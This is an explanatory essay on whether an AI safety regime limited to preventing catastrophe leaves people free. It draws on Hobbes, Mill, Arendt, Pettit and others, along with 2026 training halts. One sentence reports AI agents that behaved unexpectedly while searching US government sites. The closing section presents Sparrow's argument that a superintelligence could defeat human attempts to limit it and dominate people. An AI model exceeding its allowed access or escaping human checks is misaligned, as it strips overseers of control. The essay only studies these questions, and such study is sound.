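# Security and self-government under AI safety regimes

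## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

An AI safety regime is a set of rules, enforced by people or machines, for keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some regimes would only prevent catastrophes and leave everything else alone. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether people are free when a ruler protects them and otherwise lets them be, and AI makes that disagreement practical. The question is whether a regime that only prevents catastrophes can still let people challenge its decisions, share in making them and control its rules, or whether people who have only security remain unfree.

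### The halted training run

Imagine that a company is training a new model, the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a working AI system. An international inspectorate monitors the chips in every large data centre. Its technicians copy the half-trained model, test it, and find that it can guide a person with no laboratory experience through making a pathogen able to kill millions. Under a secret rule written by its directors, the inspectorate sends a command to the chips that stops the run. It announces nothing, and the company's engineers take the resulting error code for a hardware fault and move on to another design after a month of failed restarts.

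Suppose also that the inspectors got everything right. The danger was real, no milder measure would have worked, nobody on the staff gained from the halt, and everyone is safer. But the engineers could not have learned of the decision, challenged it or changed the rule behind it. Neither could a hospital that had hoped to use the model to look for new antibiotics, or any of the billions of people the inspectors protected. What, if anything, do they lack?

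They are safe, and most of them also have negative liberty, which is the absence of interference with what a person might choose to do. The inspectors interfered with the engineers and deprived the hospital of a tool, but they left nearly everyone else's options unchanged.

"Nothing" is a respectable answer, and a historical case supports it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an episode in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Millions of people, perhaps billions, owed their lives to a decision they knew nothing about, and hardly anyone would say that Arkhipov made them less free.

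Arkhipov acted once, but the inspectorate holds a standing power, and people will live under it for as long as it lasts. Any complaint they have would be more about that power than about what the inspectors did on one night. In *AI at the nexus of security and freedom*, the political scientist Daniel Trusilo (2026) calls this complaint a loss of agency, which he finds in decisions "made on our behalf and outside our awareness", including decisions that promise protection. His examples are everyday ones, such as security cameras in a town square, and they apply only partly here, because a camera changes what it is like to cross the square, whereas most people would notice no difference after the halted run.

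### The terms

A *security regime* is a set of rules and enforcers whose only mandate is to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. The imagined inspectorate is one example. A national agency, a group of companies or a "night-watchman" superintelligence could also fill the role. The last is an AI system far more capable than people that would have the sole job of stopping catastrophes. The mandate limits a regime's purpose but does not by itself limit its means. To stop one training run, the imagined inspectors had to watch every large data centre and hold a switch for each.

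*Catastrophic harm* is harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or a permanent loss of humanity's options. Hendrycks and colleagues use "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including both extinction and a permanent dystopian society. People disagree about where to draw the line, and whoever draws it also decides what the regime covers. The same overview lists mass unemployment among the possible results of a race between AI developers. An inspectorate that treated unemployment as a catastrophe could halt a model because it did office work well enough to replace people. If a permanent loss of options counts as a catastrophe, then a security regime that nobody could ever correct might be an instance of the harm it exists to prevent. A reader who cares only about survival can avoid this result by dropping the loss of options from the definition, but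 the definition would then exclude a dystopia that keeps everyone alive.

*The governed* are all the people whom the regime binds or protects, whether or not they have a vote in the states that run it. This group can be much larger than the electorate of those states. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

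*Contestation* means challenging a decision before a body that must answer and can change it. In the imagined case, the company would need notice of the halt, some account of the reasons, and a tribunal with authority to restart the run; an address for complaints would not be enough. Anthropic had this kind of contestation when it sued over a separate measure, the Defense Department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk to national security. A federal judge in California overturned the designation in August 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found the designation retaliatory and saw no credible threat. Techdirt's *administrative procedure act* reports that the court also found the government had denied Anthropic due process before the designation. But the company's interests may differ from those of the people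 who use its models or fear them.

*Participation* means taking part in making a decision. People who merely benefit from a decision have not participated in it, and neither have people whom officials consult but may ignore. If the inspectorate gave randomly chosen citizens votes on the panel that orders halts, those citizens would participate. The engineers might still have no appeal against the panel, and a company might have a good means of appeal without having a vote.

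*Self-government* is the standing power of the governed to set, revise and end the terms on which they are ruled. Citizens who vote on every halt, under a danger threshold fixed by a treaty that nobody can amend, participate without governing themselves. But a people could adopt the inspectorate's rule by vote, let experts apply it in secret for a year, and keep the power to dismiss them. They would still be self-governing, even though they took no part in any particular halt. In the imagined case, the governed lack self-government because they never adopted the rule, cannot read it and cannot withdraw it, not because of the silence about one night's work. This arrangement is *guardianship*, rule by people who supposedly know best, without control by the ruled. Many critics of guardianship add that it involves *domination*, subjection to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not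 it ever does.

*Lock-in* is an arrangement that later generations can no longer change. The inspectorate could be answerable to no one today without being locked in, since a later treaty might replace it. Its founders would lock it in if they built the shutdown command into chip manufacture so deeply that no successor could remove it. Self-government does not guarantee protection against lock-in, because a well-informed generation might vote for controls that nobody can undo, which would deny later generations the same power to govern themselves.

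### Five degrees of say

Several arrangements lie between the inspectorate's silence and full control by the governed. The ladder below orders them by how much the governed can do.

| Degree of say | What the governed can do | In the case of the halted run |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn the rule, the decision and the reasons | The inspectorate publishes its danger threshold and announces the halt |
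| Being consulted | Give views that the deciders may ignore | The inspectorate invites comments on a draft threshold |
| Being able to challenge | Take a decision to a body that must answer and can change it | The company or the hospital asks a tribunal to lift the halt |
| Sharing in the decision | Hold seats or votes that can alter the result | Representatives of the public vote on whether to stop the run |
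| Being able to revise or end the regime | Change the rules, replace the enforcers or dissolve the body | An assembly moves the threshold or closes the inspectorate |

The model is an older ladder from American urban planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A ladder of citizen participation*, defined citizen participation as citizen power and arranged it in eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism. Under placation, citizens may advise, but the powerholders keep "the continued right to decide". In her view, citizens have real power starting at partnership, where they can negotiate. She argued that the lower rungs can do damage, because participation that shifts no power lets the powerholders claim to have considered all sides while only some of those sides benefit.

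The five-degree version leaves out her two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, which give people no say at all. It adds the ability to challenge, which was not a separate rung on her ladder. A security regime may have to act within hours, before anyone outside it can take part, and a later appeal may then be the most say a person can have over a single decision. The top degree concerns the regime itself, not individual decisions made under it.

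The degrees do not always come in order. Voters may be able to abolish an agency whose individual decisions they never see, although they will then vote with only partial information. Different people may also have different degrees of say under the same regime. A company may be able to appeal decisions, while citizens of the host state can vote and foreigners can only learn what was decided. A claim that a regime "gives people a say" therefore means little unless it specifies which people have a say and over what.

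The public can be informed about some parts of a safety regime and not others. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export-control rules have for decades published thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The inspectorate could likewise publish its threshold and keep its pathogen tests secret. In the United States, even this lowest degree, being informed, was in dispute in 2026. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that security tests could contain classified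 information and that officials have no duty to publicize even the unclassified parts. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

### Three claims about security and freedom

Debates about safety regimes often run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

- Security is necessary for freedom.
- Security is sufficient for freedom.
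- Security requires giving up some freedom.

The claim that security is necessary is hard to deny in its extreme form, because dead people cannot make choices. Trusilo holds a milder version, in which people need enough stability to work toward their goals and enough safety to share opinions without fear. How much is enough is less clear. People in October 1962 lived with a real chance of nuclear war, and few of them would have called themselves unfree because of it.

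The halted run tests the claim that security is sufficient for freedom. If it is, the people whom the inspectors protected have everything freedom requires. Trusilo's own account of a free choice counts against this, since it requires real options, trustworthy information and time to think, and a person can be safe without any of these. A defender of the narrow mandate can reply that the regime takes none of them away, because it only prevents catastrophe and leaves people free to pursue the rest through ordinary politics. This reply works as long as people can influence everything that matters through ordinary politics, but in the imagined case they cannot influence the inspectorate that way.

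For the engineers, security clearly meant less freedom, since they lost the chance to finish their model. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. When many groups can build something dangerous, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone, and restraint by the others then protects no one. They recommend, among other measures, restricting access to the most dangerous models. Their argument supports limiting what people may do, but it does not settle who should impose the limit or who may lift it. A people can impose such a limit on itself and keep the power to lift it later.

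Much of the confusion comes from moving between these claims without the separate argument that each step needs. One speaker may start from the truth that nothing is possible without survival, then treat survival as all that a regime owes anyone. Another may show that somebody must be able to stop a training run, then conclude that the public should have no control over whoever has that power.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

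A government order has already led to a real halt. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic said the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., contained no specific details of the security concern. As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains, the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. This halt was milder than the imagined one because it concerned finished models and the public knew of it within hours. Even so, Anthropic could not explain the reasons to its customers, because it did not have them. Expertise may also have had little influence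 on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes it to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, with the government's own centre for testing frontier models only peripherally involved.

Companies have stopped work too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block the training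 of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards did not match those capabilities. An agency with that power would resemble the imagined inspectorate, although a legislature would have created it.

People disagree about who should hold the power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that works with parliaments, warned before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that leaving safety measures to the industry "risks ceding democratic sovereignty". The companies also talk about control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. "People in control" can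 mean that human beings are in charge or that the governed are, and the halted run fits only the first meaning.

The speed of AI progress makes all this harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named the rate of progress since roughly the summer as his first reason for slowing down, so that risk prevention can keep up. Fast progress strengthens the case for a body that can act without seeking approval. It also means that such a body may make many consequential decisions before anyone has settled how to hold it to account. De Mooy warns that a review process built on White House discretion could become the permanent structure of AI governance without public input.

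## Are people who are kept safe thereby free?

In *Leviathan* (1651), written towards the end of the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes argued for giving a ruler a free hand to prevent disaster. He held that people under such a ruler keep all the liberty a subject can have. Most later philosophers agreed with him that people need protection, but many denied that protection makes people free.

### Why protection might come first

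Hobbes's argument runs in five steps.

1. People want to stay alive and to live in some comfort.
2. They compete for honour, and many think themselves wiser than whoever governs. Without a common power to restrain them, each has to rely on his own strength. Promises do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words".
3. Small alliances do not deter a strong enemy, and large ones fall apart once the war is over.
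4. Only a lasting power that everyone fears can keep the peace. People create it when each agrees with every other to authorise whatever one man, or one assembly, does on their behalf.
5. Whoever has the task of keeping the peace must also judge what peace requires. The ruler's power therefore has no limits that subjects can enforce.

The first four steps make a good case for some common power, but the fifth needs a separate defence. Hobbes argues that if subjects could hold the ruler to conditions, some would say he had broken them and others would deny it. With no judge above both sides, they would go back to fighting. Hobbes blamed the civil war on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereign power.

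He is right that no constitution can guarantee its own enforcement, since a ruler can always defy a court. But his fifth step needs the stronger claim that limited governments cannot keep the peace. That is a prediction about politics, and history counts against it, since many limited governments have kept the peace for generations.

Hobbes also argues that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. Someone who fears catastrophic harm from AI can strengthen the comparison, because people can rebuild after a war but not after extinction. But this compares protection with no protection, so it gives no reason to prefer an unlimited protector to a limited one. Later in the century, John Locke thought it foolish to seek safety from other people by submitting to an absolute ruler, which he compared to escaping from foxes by submitting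 to a lion.

In *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, the thirtieth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives the ruler the task of keeping the people safe, and by safety he means the "Contentments of life" as well as survival. He compares laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without stopping them. He considers a law bad if the people do not need it, and he says the ruler should explain the reasons for the laws he makes. The secret rule behind the halted training run would fail that last requirement. But Hobbes also holds that the ruler answers only to God and should have the people taught not to dispute his power, which leaves nobody on earth with the means to enforce the ruler's duties.

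### How much freedom protection leaves

In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Liberty of Subjects", Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles. A man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he has the strength, wit and will to do. Hobbes does not count fear as an obstacle. A man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears the ship will sink acts freely, since he could have refused, and so does a man who obeys the law because he fears prison.

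For Hobbes, a subject's liberty under a government consists mostly of whatever the law does not mention. His examples are buying and selling, choosing a home, a diet and a trade, and bringing up children. A subject may also refuse a few direct commands, such as to kill himself or to confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. His duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect him.

Hobbes therefore held that the form of government makes no difference to anyone's freedom. The republic of Lucca had the word *LIBERTAS* on its towers, but he thought this did not show that its citizens had more liberty than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople. He argued that the liberty Greek and Roman writers praised was the independence of their cities, and that their readers mistook it for a right of each person.

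Isaiah Berlin came close to this view three centuries later, though he was a liberal and had no wish to defend absolute rule. In his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he separated the question of who governs a person from that of how far government interferes with that person. A liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects much more freedom than a democracy leaves its citizens. Berlin suggested that original thinkers may have been persecuted less in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. He concluded that individual liberty has no necessary connection with democratic rule.

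This is correct as a point of logic, since the idea of a despot who leaves people alone contains no contradiction. But he may not go on leaving them alone, and Berlin allowed that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than other systems. Philip Pettit, a contemporary political philosopher, would say that the subjects live under domination however long the despot's restraint lasts.

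Berlin's definition of liberty also poses a problem for the claim that a well-protected people lacks nothing. He first described liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, but later withdrew this because it implied that people could become freer by learning to want less. He then said that liberty depends on how many doors are open to a person, whether or not the person wants to walk through them. Voting, standing for office and appealing against a decision are doors too, and a despot keeps them shut, so people without a say have somewhat less freedom even on Berlin's terms. A defender of the despot can reply that these doors matter less than the ones the despot leaves open, and people will disagree about that.

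### Fear of the protector

The French jurist Montesquieu's definition of political liberty seems to imply that people who are kept safe are free. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he complains that people have confused the power of the people with their liberty. He defines political liberty for the individual as "a tranquillity of mind arising from the opinion each person has of his safety". The next book, *Of the Laws That Form Political Liberty, in Relation to the Subject*, adds that a subject may be free in fact under a constitution that is not free.

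The word "opinion" causes two problems. If liberty is the belief that one is safe, then an unsuspecting person whom the government is about to arrest is free until the officers arrive. Secret protection would also add nothing to anyone's liberty. In the case of the halted run, nobody outside the inspectorate knew about the pathogen, so the halt made no one feel safer. Montesquieu's twelfth book allows another definition, in which liberty consists in security *or* in the opinion of it. A defender of security would do better to define liberty as actual security.

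People may also need to be safe from those who govern them. Montesquieu requires a government under which "one man need not be afraid of another", and that includes ministers, judges and police. He argues from experience that anyone with power tends to abuse it, so one power must check another. He therefore holds that the same people should not make the laws, carry them out and judge those accused of breaking them. He found less liberty in the Italian republics, where one body held all three powers, than in the monarchies of Europe. He cites the state inquisitors of Venice and the lion's mouth into which any informer could drop a written accusation at any hour. Montesquieu agrees with Hobbes that a subject's liberty is a kind of security, but this is why he rejects the undivided power that Hobbes recommended.

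Montesquieu's definition of liberty as tranquillity of mind does not imply self-government, because a person could feel quite safe under laws he had no part in making, so long as independent judges applied them. Montesquieu wanted the people to hold the legislative power through representatives, but he based this on a separate premise, that a free agent "ought to be his own governor". Even then, he thought the people fit only to choose representatives, and he would have denied the vote to those whose condition was so low that others supposed them to have no will of their own.

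The disagreement about safety is easiest to see in ostracism, a practice in ancient Athens that let citizens vote to banish a powerful man for ten years. Hobbes observed that they asked what harm the man might do, never what crime he had committed. They sometimes banished a man like Aristides for his reputation for justice, and once banished a clown called Hyperbolus as a joke. Hobbes thought they had every right to do so. The Swiss-French writer and politician Benjamin Constant called the practice a revolting iniquity in his 1819 lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. He argued that an assembly that exiles someone for reasons of public safety commits a crime against public safety, which depends on respect for the laws and their procedures. Montesquieu allowed an exception when a legislature fears a secret conspiracy. It may then let the executive imprison suspects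 for a short and limited time, so that they lose their liberty for a while "to preserve it for ever".

Ostracism was preventive, quick and free of legal formality, much like the powers people propose for a security regime. It is also a problem for advocates of political participation, because every citizen had a vote and this did not protect Aristides from exile. A right to challenge the decision would have served him better.

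### What safe people may still lack

In *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, Baruch Spinoza agrees with Hobbes that the state exists for the peace and security of life, but he denies that peace is the absence of war. If the subjects stay quiet because they are terrified, the state is merely "without war", in Jonathan Bennett's modernised English. If they have learned only to follow like sheep, Spinoza would sooner call the state a wasteland than a commonwealth. He acknowledged that no state of his time had lasted as long without great change as that of the Turks, while popular governments were always breaking up, but answered that if slavery counts as peace, then nothing is more wretched than peace.

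Spinoza's argument rests on his view that human life consists mostly in the use of reason and only secondarily in "the circulation of the blood". He says that a free multitude, meaning a people that has set up its own state, acts more from hope than from fear and tries to make something of life. A conquered people, whom he calls slaves, acts more from fear and tries only to avoid death.

Part of this dispute is about the word "peace", which Hobbes could give up without weakening his argument, since he too wanted more for the people than survival. The main disagreement is about fear. Hobbes thinks that a promise made from fear is as free as any other. Spinoza thinks that a frightened person is under someone else's control, and he lists four ways to gain such control over a person: tie him up, take away his weapons and means of escape, frighten him, or do him such favours that he would rather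 live by his benefactor's opinion than by his own. Spinoza says that tying someone up controls only his body, whereas fear and favours also control his mind for as long as the fear or hope lasts.

Spinoza's point about favours is the hardest for a kindly protector to answer. People who owe their survival to someone may stop judging him, but they don't have to. People can be grateful to a fire brigade and still vote to cut its budget. Spinoza has identified a danger of dependence, but he hasn't proved that every protected person is a slave.

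Spinoza's argument also requires less participation than it may seem to. A multitude is free because it founded the state and lives by hope, however many or few of its people sit in the councils. He says that only the supreme authority may handle public business, and that a subject who does so on his own initiative is a usurper, even with the best intentions. A free people could therefore set up a strong body to guard against one particular danger. Fear of that danger would make them less free only if it came to govern the rest of their lives. But Spinoza would have opposed trusting the body blindly, because he thought that no state should leave the common good entirely to any one person's good faith.

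In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill challenges a common saying of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He supposes a despot who sees everything, oppresses nobody and manages all the nation's affairs well, and argues that the people would still become passive. In his view, people develop their minds and moral feelings by using them. Few will think hard about public questions when their thoughts can have no effect, and people who never do anything for their country soon stop caring about it.

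The doubtful step in Mill's argument is the claim that people without political power will have stunted faculties. Immanuel Kant wrote his greatest work under Frederick the Great, and Mill himself expected that a despotism might have learned men. A protector with a narrow task would also leave people their juries, town councils and parliaments, and Mill thought that taking part in such bodies taught public spirit. His argument therefore counts heavily against a despot who runs everything, but much less against a body that only prevents catastrophes, unless that body comes to decide most of what matters.

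Mill's second argument is harder to answer by giving the regime a narrow mandate. If a despot allows a free press and open discussion, people will form opinions about his decisions, and some will oppose him. If he gives way to the majority, he becomes a constitutional king. Otherwise, he must govern against a hostile public or silence it. A security regime in an open society would face the same choice once the public had its own view of where the danger threshold should lie.

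John Stuart Mill allowed exceptions to self-government. He accepted temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator used his power to remove whatever kept the nation from freedom. He also accepted despotism for peoples he considered unready to govern themselves, a view that helped justify his own career at the East India Company. Any guardian can claim this second exception by declaring that the public is not yet competent to judge.

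### Freedom as a share in public affairs

Mill's passive people are badly developed, but that alone does not show that they are unfree. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued that they are unfree. In *On Revolution* (1963), she distinguished freedom from liberation and limited government, which people often mistake for it. Liberation removes oppression, and people can have it under a king who respects their rights. Limited government protects people from the state without giving them a share in running it. In her view, freedom exists where people speak and act together on their common affairs, which requires a public place where they can meet as equals.

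Hannah Arendt's essay "What Is Freedom?" (1961) traces the confusion of freedom with security to political thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. She says they treated politics as a means to security and moved freedom out of politics into private life. She remarks that even Montesquieu sometimes equated political freedom with security.

If freedom means taking part in public life, as Arendt argues, then people with perfect security and no public life are not free. The answer depends almost entirely on whether that definition is right. She supports it with history, chiefly the citizens of the Greek cities and the American revolutionaries, who discovered that they enjoyed their assemblies and called the enjoyment "public happiness". These examples show that taking part can be a great good and that people have called it freedom, but not that it is the only kind of freedom. A prisoner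 released after ten years has gained freedom before he takes any part in public life. Arendt would say that he has gained only liberation, but few people would use the words that way.

Berlin thought that people who demand self-rule often want recognition, and that some would rather have a harsh ruler from their own group than a gentle one who looks down on them. He considered recognition a deep human need, related to liberty but distinct from it. On his view, the people in the case of the halted run could be free and still have a real complaint, because the inspectors treated them as people whose opinion did not matter.

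Critics have also objected that Arendt's ideal suits only an active few, and she came close to agreeing. At the end of *On Revolution* she imagines a system of councils whose members select themselves by taking part, and she accepts that this would end general suffrage as people now know it. The rest would exclude themselves, and she counts the freedom to stay out of politics among the important liberties of the modern world.

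The strength of the objection to Arendt depends on whether freedom requires taking part in government or only having the right to. If it requires taking part, most citizens of most democracies are unfree on most days, which is hard to believe. If the right is enough, a person who stays at home can be as free as an activist. Arendt's own formula in *On Revolution* is a right to participate in government. This version is more modest and easier to defend, but it counts against her councils, which would leave people who stay away without a vote. It also implies that people lose something when a regime shuts them out, even if they would never have taken part.

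### The wish to be left alone

Constant had studied the same Greek cities and concluded that modern people could not live like that and mostly did not want to. For the ancients, liberty meant debating war and peace in the public square, voting on laws and judging their magistrates. In return, they put up with close control of their private lives. Constant says that a musician in Sparta could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates.

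Three changes had made this bargain a bad one. Modern states are so large that one person's vote has no visible effect. Modern citizens have no slaves to do their work, and without slaves 20,000 Athenians could never have spent every day in discussion. And commerce fills people's time and gives them a taste for independence. Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*, describes the result as the liberty of diverse people with different trades, recreations and faiths. People now give up more to take part in government and get less in return, so they prefer to get on with their own lives.

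Constant's argument is also the best form of the reply that most people do not want a say. He used it to support government by representatives, but it does not support a government that nobody can dismiss. He compares citizens to a rich man who hires a steward because he has better things to do than run his estate, and who, unless he is an idiot, watches the steward closely and reserves the right to dismiss him. Similarly, people who would hate to sit on a safety panel may still want somebody to be able to replace its members.

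Constant held that individual liberty is the true modern liberty, but that political liberty is indispensable because it guarantees individual liberty. He thought modern people were in danger of forgetting this. Their rulers would offer to look after their happiness and spare them all troubles "except those of obeying and paying". Absorbed in private life, people would accept, giving up their political liberty, and would then lose their private life as well.

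The weak point is the word "therefore", because a guarantee is indispensable only if nothing else can provide the same protection. Constant had seen the French Revolution and Napoleon, and had good reason to doubt that unwatched rulers would respect anyone's independence. But if a say in government is valuable only as a guarantee, a more reliable guarantee could replace it, and a defender of guardianship will claim to have one. Constant needs either an argument that no substitute could work or a second reason to value political liberty. The contemporary philosopher Henry Shue has made an argument of the first kind about rights to security. Constant gave a second reason at the end of his lecture, where he called political liberty the best means people have of developing themselves. Mill later based his case against the good despot on much the same idea.

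### Five theories of consent and the governance of AI

Many of these arguments belong to social contract theory, which concerns the terms on which people could agree to be ruled. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) used this theory to assess how governments use and regulate AI. They compared what five theorists would require for authority to be legitimate and for people to have consented to it. The comparison was conceptual, and they collected no new data.

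Legitimacy can be procedural, moral-substantive or recognitional. Procedural legitimacy depends on following established rules. Moral-substantive legitimacy depends on meeting standards such as fairness or the protection of rights. Recognitional legitimacy depends on whether the people under an authority accept its right to govern. Consent can be explicit, tacit (as when someone simply lives in a country) or hypothetical, meaning that reasonable people would agree under fair conditions.

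| Theorist | What legitimate authority requires | The problem with AI that Chung and Schiff identify |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A ruler able to keep order | Harms from opacity and profiling are neither violent nor visible, so his test misses them |
| Locke | Known laws that protect rights, and consent that people can withdraw | People cannot realistically opt out of public services that run on AI |
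| Rousseau | Citizens who write the laws they obey | Technical systems contain rules that citizens neither see nor shape |
| Rawls | Principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society | Citizens cannot check the reasons behind opaque decisions |
| Nozick | Respect for property and voluntary agreement | Private platforms can gain great power without violating anyone's property |

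Chung and Schiff conclude that AI governance has a legitimacy gap under all five theories, that the gap comes from the structure of AI systems and their control, and that no single theory can close it. Their arguments differ between theories, however. They argue that AI governance fails the standards set by Locke, Rousseau and Rawls, but their objection to Hobbes and Nozick is mainly that those standards are too weak to capture the harm. For example, they say a Hobbesian government could justify predictive policing tools simply because crime fell. A defender of security would not regard that as a failure. Their examples also come largely from welfare, policing, immigration and credit scoring, where software decides individual cases. A body that occasionally halts a training run raises the question of consent in a different form.

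The proposed remedy combines clear responsibility from Hobbes, reversible decisions from Locke, public participation from Rousseau, tests of fairness from Rawls and safeguards against coercion from Nozick. In practice, this would mean citizen juries for high-stakes systems, independent audits and several layers of oversight.

The Hobbesian part does not fit Hobbes very well. Chung and Schiff want a named authority that is legally accountable for each system, whereas Hobbes's sovereign answers only to God and, by definition, cannot wrong a subject. They take from him the idea that someone must clearly be in charge, but the accountability has to come from elsewhere in the tradition.

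They also point out that all five theorists had a single state in mind, while AI systems cross borders. They therefore suggest combining local participation, national accountability and transnational ethics councils, but give no rule for deciding which prevails when these disagree. Hobbes thought that civil wars began with disagreements that had no final judge.

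## Does a protector that never abuses its power still take away freedom?

Mill feared that even a perfect despot would make his people passive. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree, even if they do not become passive, whenever someone could interfere with them at will and they have no means of stopping it. If Pettit is right, a regime could prevent every catastrophe, never misuse its power and still leave everyone under it unfree.

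### The kindly master

Pettit calls his theory republican because it revives the Roman idea that a free person has no master. His main example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Measured by negative liberty, the absence of interference, the slave is as free as his neighbours. Pettit takes this as a sign that the measure is flawed, because the slave can do what he wants only while the master remains well disposed, so he does everything by permission. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) say much the same about marriage in nineteenth-century England and America, where husbands had wide powers over their wives. A woman with a considerate husband was better off than a woman with a cruel one, but both depended on a husband's goodwill.

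Lovett and Pettit define a person as free to do something, or not to do it, to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with the choice. Interference includes threats, penalties and deception as well as force. Control over that ability has to hold even if the powerful person's wishes change, so it is not enough that he is unlikely ever to want to interfere.

Pettit called the kind of power that takes away freedom "arbitrary" in *Republicanism* (1997) and "uncontrolled" in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He considered power arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A careless reader could take this to excuse a wise protector who always serves people's interests. The word "uncontrolled" rules out that reading, because people do not control a protector's judgment, even when it is good.

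No law can protect anyone completely, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A slave who trusts his master and feels at ease still fails the test, because it depends on whether he has reason for fear or deference, not on how he feels.

### Why citizens must be able to contest

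Laws that protect people from masters and muggers need a state to enforce them, and the state is stronger than any master or mugger. Pettit answers that people can control the state's interference without preventing it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. The man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key that same evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes on the man's own terms. If the friend kept the key for good because he thought that best, he would dominate the man, even if his motives were kind.

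A people that feared engineered pathogens could likewise tell an agency to keep certain AI models from them. The agency would restrict them without dominating them, provided that they could take back the power they gave it. On this view, the engineers in the case of the halted run were unfree even before the inspectors stopped anything, because nobody else controlled the inspectors' power to stop the run.

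Citizens control a state partly through elections, campaigns and the courts. But if the government could safely ignore all of these, citizens would have control only for as long as the government allowed it. Pettit therefore thinks citizens must also be ready to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution.

Pettit makes contestation a condition of freedom because someone has to judge whether a decision really serves the people it affects. If officials judge this themselves, people depend on their good faith. In *Republicanism* he argued that a decision is not arbitrary if people can more or less effectively contest it when it fails to answer to their interests or ideas. He wanted challenges to be possible "from every corner of the society". This fills the gap in Constant's case for political liberty, because Pettit holds that no other guarantee could replace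 it, since a guarantor whom people cannot control is another master.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a people's control to each person's freedom. Simpson and the philosopher Niko Kolodny both object that an equal but tiny share in a decision gives no individual control over it. Pettit replies that nobody can ask for more than an equal share without dominating everyone else. That is a fair answer about what people may demand, but it doesn't show that a voter on the losing side controls anything. A right of appeal helps more than a vote because one person with a good case can win without a majority, although the judges still decide.

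### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

Writers on superintelligence have worried about the "Friendly AI" problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system keeps caring about people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue, in five steps, that solving this problem would not save human freedom.

1. A superintelligent AI could interfere in human choices, and people could not stop it. Sparrow takes this from the literature on superintelligence, whose authors expect such a system to defeat human attempts to limit its power.
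2. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do. It does not change what it could do.
3. Power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can check it when its reasons fail to convince them.
4. People could not check a friendly superintelligence, so it would dominate them.
5. People under domination are unfree, however well their ruler treats them.

Sparrow builds the paper around computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark about machines taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." A dog may be free to run and play around the house, but only as long as its owner allows it. Dogs and cats also try to please the people who feed them, and Sparrow expects humans would pander to a superintelligence in the same way, in case it turned against them.

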